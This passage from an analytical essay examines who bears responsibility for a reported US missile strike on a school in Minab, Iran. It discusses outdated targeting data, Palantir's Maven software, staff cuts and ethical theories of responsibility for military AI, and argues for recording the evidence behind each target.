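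The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The school was clearly identifiable as civilian, and the mission found no evidence of military use. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission considered the school building the intended point of impact, which would rule out a stray missile meant for the base.

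The mission also concluded that the United States attacked while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission considered this reckless rather than merely negligent.

That is hard to reconcile with reviewers who were confident that the site was military. Both accounts could be true if people knew in general that they were relying on old data and hurried checks but had no particular doubt about this building. Or one person may have had doubts that never reached the others. The mission attributes the recklessness to "the US", but a criminal court would have to find that an individual was reckless. The judges of the International Criminal Court have also held that recklessness is not enough under the court's default rule.

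The two accounts also differ on why the building was a target. According to The Straits Times, the mission says the United States relied on intelligence it had not adequately verified, which suggested that a senior Iranian commander was there. The Pentagon officials stress the old classification. A planner might have had both reasons, but a report about a commander's movements needs different checks from a database entry about a building.

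The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, which is not binding. The Pentagon had begun its own investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. CNN's sources said the Pentagon never authorised the third phase of the damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally work out why the mistake happened.

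By mid-October, officials were saying that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon called it ongoing. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth on 8 October pressing him for answers about civilian casualties, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful". A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. Unless the bill also sets a date for completion, the Pentagon could avoid the deadline by never declaring the investigation complete.

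The press accounts up to then mention no discipline or prosecution. The legal argument continued in November. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examined the available evidence on whether the strike broke the law of war. They considered American accountability in *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

### What each person controlled and knew

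The table sets out the case against each person or body, assuming the officials' account is right. The last column is a judgement about what each should have found out, and the Pentagon's report could change it.

| Person or body | What they controlled | What they reportedly knew or believed | What they should have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | A note in one system | The site had changed | Perhaps that targeting staff would not see the note |
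| Defense Intelligence Agency | The data supplied to Centcom | Unclear | That the entry needed checking |
| Palantir | What Maven was built to check | That finding faults in the intelligence was not its job | Perhaps that some users expected Maven to do it |
| Centcom's targeting staff | Which sites went into Maven, and some of the later checks | The site was military | How old the evidence was, and what Maven did not check |
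| Whoever approved the strike | Whether to attack this target | Probably that confidence was high | What that confidence rested on |
| Hegseth | The size of the civilian-harm teams | The teams had shrunk | Which checks would stop as a result |
| Leaders who ordered the opening attack | Its scale and timing | Unclear | That haste would let errors through |
| Launch crew | Firing the missiles | The coordinates | Probably nothing more |

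The analyst knew that the site had changed but not that anyone would attack it seven years later, and whoever approved the attack apparently didn't know about the change. There may therefore be no single person who had both control over the attack and knowledge of the change, even though the American government as a whole had all the information it needed.

The analyst noticed the change and recorded it, and so seems the least to blame of those who handled the intelligence. The fault lies more with whoever ran two systems that held contradictory information about one building and assigned nobody to compare them, though that person may have left the post years ago.

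Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the quality of the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there is no sign its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. But they also said that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them, and some of Centcom's staff did expect Maven to flag stale information. Palantir employs former senior officers inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running. If they heard staff there talk as though Maven checked the age of the intelligence, the company had a duty to correct them, whatever the contract said. Otherwise, Palantir's defence is fairly good.

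After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically feasible before February, but not that anyone had asked for it or that Palantir had a duty to provide it.

The targeting staff's expectation resembles automation bias, in which people overestimate how well a machine does its job, but these staff seem to have believed that Maven checked for old data, which was not one of its functions. It is unclear why they believed this. If their training told them so, most of the blame moves to the trainers, but if they only assumed it, they are at fault for not asking.

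The case against the senior leaders is that staff cuts left too few people to check the targets properly. Centcom had ten civilian-harm specialists before the cuts and one afterwards. If a proper look at recent images takes half an hour per target, a list of 1,000 targets needs 500 hours of work. Ten people could finish that in five ten-hour days, while one person would need fifty. The half-hour is only a guess, but one person could not have finished even a much quicker check in the time available.

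The leaders could have foreseen a mistake of this kind even if they had never heard of this school and were entitled to assume that the staff had checked it. If only 1 in 200 entries on a list of 1,000 was badly out of date, the list would contain five wrong buildings. Someone who orders an attack on that scale, at that speed and with most of the civilian-harm staff gone, takes a risk with the lives of people she cannot identify. Whether the risk was justified depends partly on how valuable surprise was, and on whether the forces could have struck, say, the 300 best-checked targets first.

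### How the rival views apply

The argument that nobody is responsible fits Minab badly, at least in the form that Sparrow and Matthias gave it. Their argument concerns machines that form their own aims or learn things their makers couldn't predict, whereas the officials said the fatal error was in an ordinary database entry that a person could have corrected. The error was also unlike the once-in-300-years rain that destroys the bridge in Simpson and Müller's example, because evidence of it had been visible from space for nearly a decade. Sparrow's example of a pilot misled by a wrong icon applies to the launch crew, who had coordinates but no practical way to look at the building.

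Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account fits the strike better. They describe programmers who leave a system's use to a commander who overestimates it, which almost exactly matches Palantir's statement and the staff's expectations. The targeting process also fails their tracking condition, because the recommendation did not change when the building became a school. The failure lay in the whole arrangement of people, databases and software. Better software alone might not have fixed it, since the analyst's note was in a different system.

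Wood's approach would have been to set a limit beforehand. The no-strike list is one such limit, but it protects only places that someone has entered on it. A limit on the age of evidence would have helped more here. For example, Centcom could have barred strikes on any building that nobody had examined in images from the past six months. Such a rule needs no judgement about the value of a life, and software can enforce it by comparing dates. Wood also complains that decision support tempts people to hand over their choices. The staff who expected Maven to do their checking are some evidence for this, but the case provides little evidence about whether users of autonomous weapons are more careful.

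The strongest account holds that several people share responsibility. Each of them could probably have prevented the deaths by doing one thing differently, so each can be responsible for the whole outcome, as in the case of the 200 buildings. Officials described many small failures, but that description should not make any of them morally minor. On the published account, no one's post clearly carried the duty to connect the analyst's system to the main database or to tell the staff what Maven could not do. An armed force that leaves such duties unassigned is at fault for that, even if no individual neglected an order.

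Chomanski's doubts about accepting responsibility in advance look stronger after Minab. The United States has not accepted that its missiles hit the school. It is hard to believe that a signature accepting responsibility before the war would have led to consequences for the person who signed.

Compensation has not progressed either, although the mission urged full compensation for the victims. If the strict liability Crootof proposes covered only autonomous weapons, the families would have to prove negligence, and the best evidence of it is in a report that the Pentagon controls.

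Heller would point out that armed forces also attacked the wrong buildings before they had such software, as at Kunduz. The Minab error did not require artificial intelligence, since a clerk with a paper card index could have passed on the same outdated entry. But the software made it possible to prepare a much longer list much faster, and some staff relied on it for a check it did not perform. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", and that seems right even if everyone who handled the file acted in good faith.

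### Records of values and records of facts

Would a written value trade-off have prevented the strike? Suppose that the commander had given the supposed naval facility 100 points and subtracted 10 for each civilian death. Let *p* be the chance that the building is really a school in use, with 150 people in it who would die. If the missiles are certain to hit, then:

score for attacking = (1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 150 × 10 = 100 − 1,600*p*

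If everyone is sure that the building is military, *p* is 0 and the score is 100. Raising the weight to 5,000 points per death does not change the score, because the software multiplies the weight by zero. An inquiry that examined only the weights might find that the commander valued civilian lives highly, but it would learn nothing about why the children died.

The weights matter only once somebody records a nonzero chance, *p*, of mistaken identity. Attacking scores below zero when *p* is above 6.25 per cent at 10 points per death, or above about 1.3 per cent at 50 points. The commander's values would have been much more useful if the form had required staff to estimate *p* and give their evidence. Staff could still have written 0, but they would have had to justify it.

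A record of values would help an inquiry more if the UN mission is right that planners expected to find a senior commander in the building. If they had valued killing him at 1,000 points, with 10 points per civilian death, the score would be 1,000 − 2,500*p*, where *p* is the chance that the building was a school. The software would then recommend attacking unless *p* exceeded 40 per cent. An investigator who found those numbers would know that someone had been willing to accept a high risk of hitting a school to kill a valuable target. The law would not excuse that, because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, however valuable it is.

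Other records would have been more likely to stop this attack:

| Record | Could it have stopped the strike? | What it would tell an inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Points per civilian death | No, while the recorded doubt was zero | How much civilian harm the commander would accept |
| Date and source of the classification | Yes, if old entries required a new check | Who last confirmed what the building was |
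| Latest image examined, and by whom | Probably, since signs of a school were visible by 2018 | Whether anyone looked |
| Analysts' notes from every system | Yes, if staff had seen the 2019 note | When the information first existed |
| A list of what Maven does not check | Perhaps, if staff had then checked the data themselves | Whether they had good reason to rely on it |
| Reviewers consulted and time spent | Perhaps, if a superior had seen how little there was | Whether the pace made checking impossible |

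DeWees and colleagues could accept all of this, because they never claimed that weights would correct false beliefs. They left the estimates to machines because they assumed machines would estimate better than people do. At Minab the software apparently reused an old human judgement, so there was little estimation for a machine to improve.

Records of checks also have weaknesses. Under pressure, staff can enter today's date after glancing at an old image. Five reviewers can sign off based on the same database entry, so each should have to name the evidence she looked at herself. Full records for 1,000 targets would take time, and a commander who insisted on them might have had to attack fewer targets on the first day.

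Software could do some of this work by holding back a target when the newest image on file is too old or when two databases identify a building differently. Palantir's new function seems to be a step in that direction. But if staff assume that it catches every outdated entry, they may stop checking the images, so their training should include cases that the function misses.
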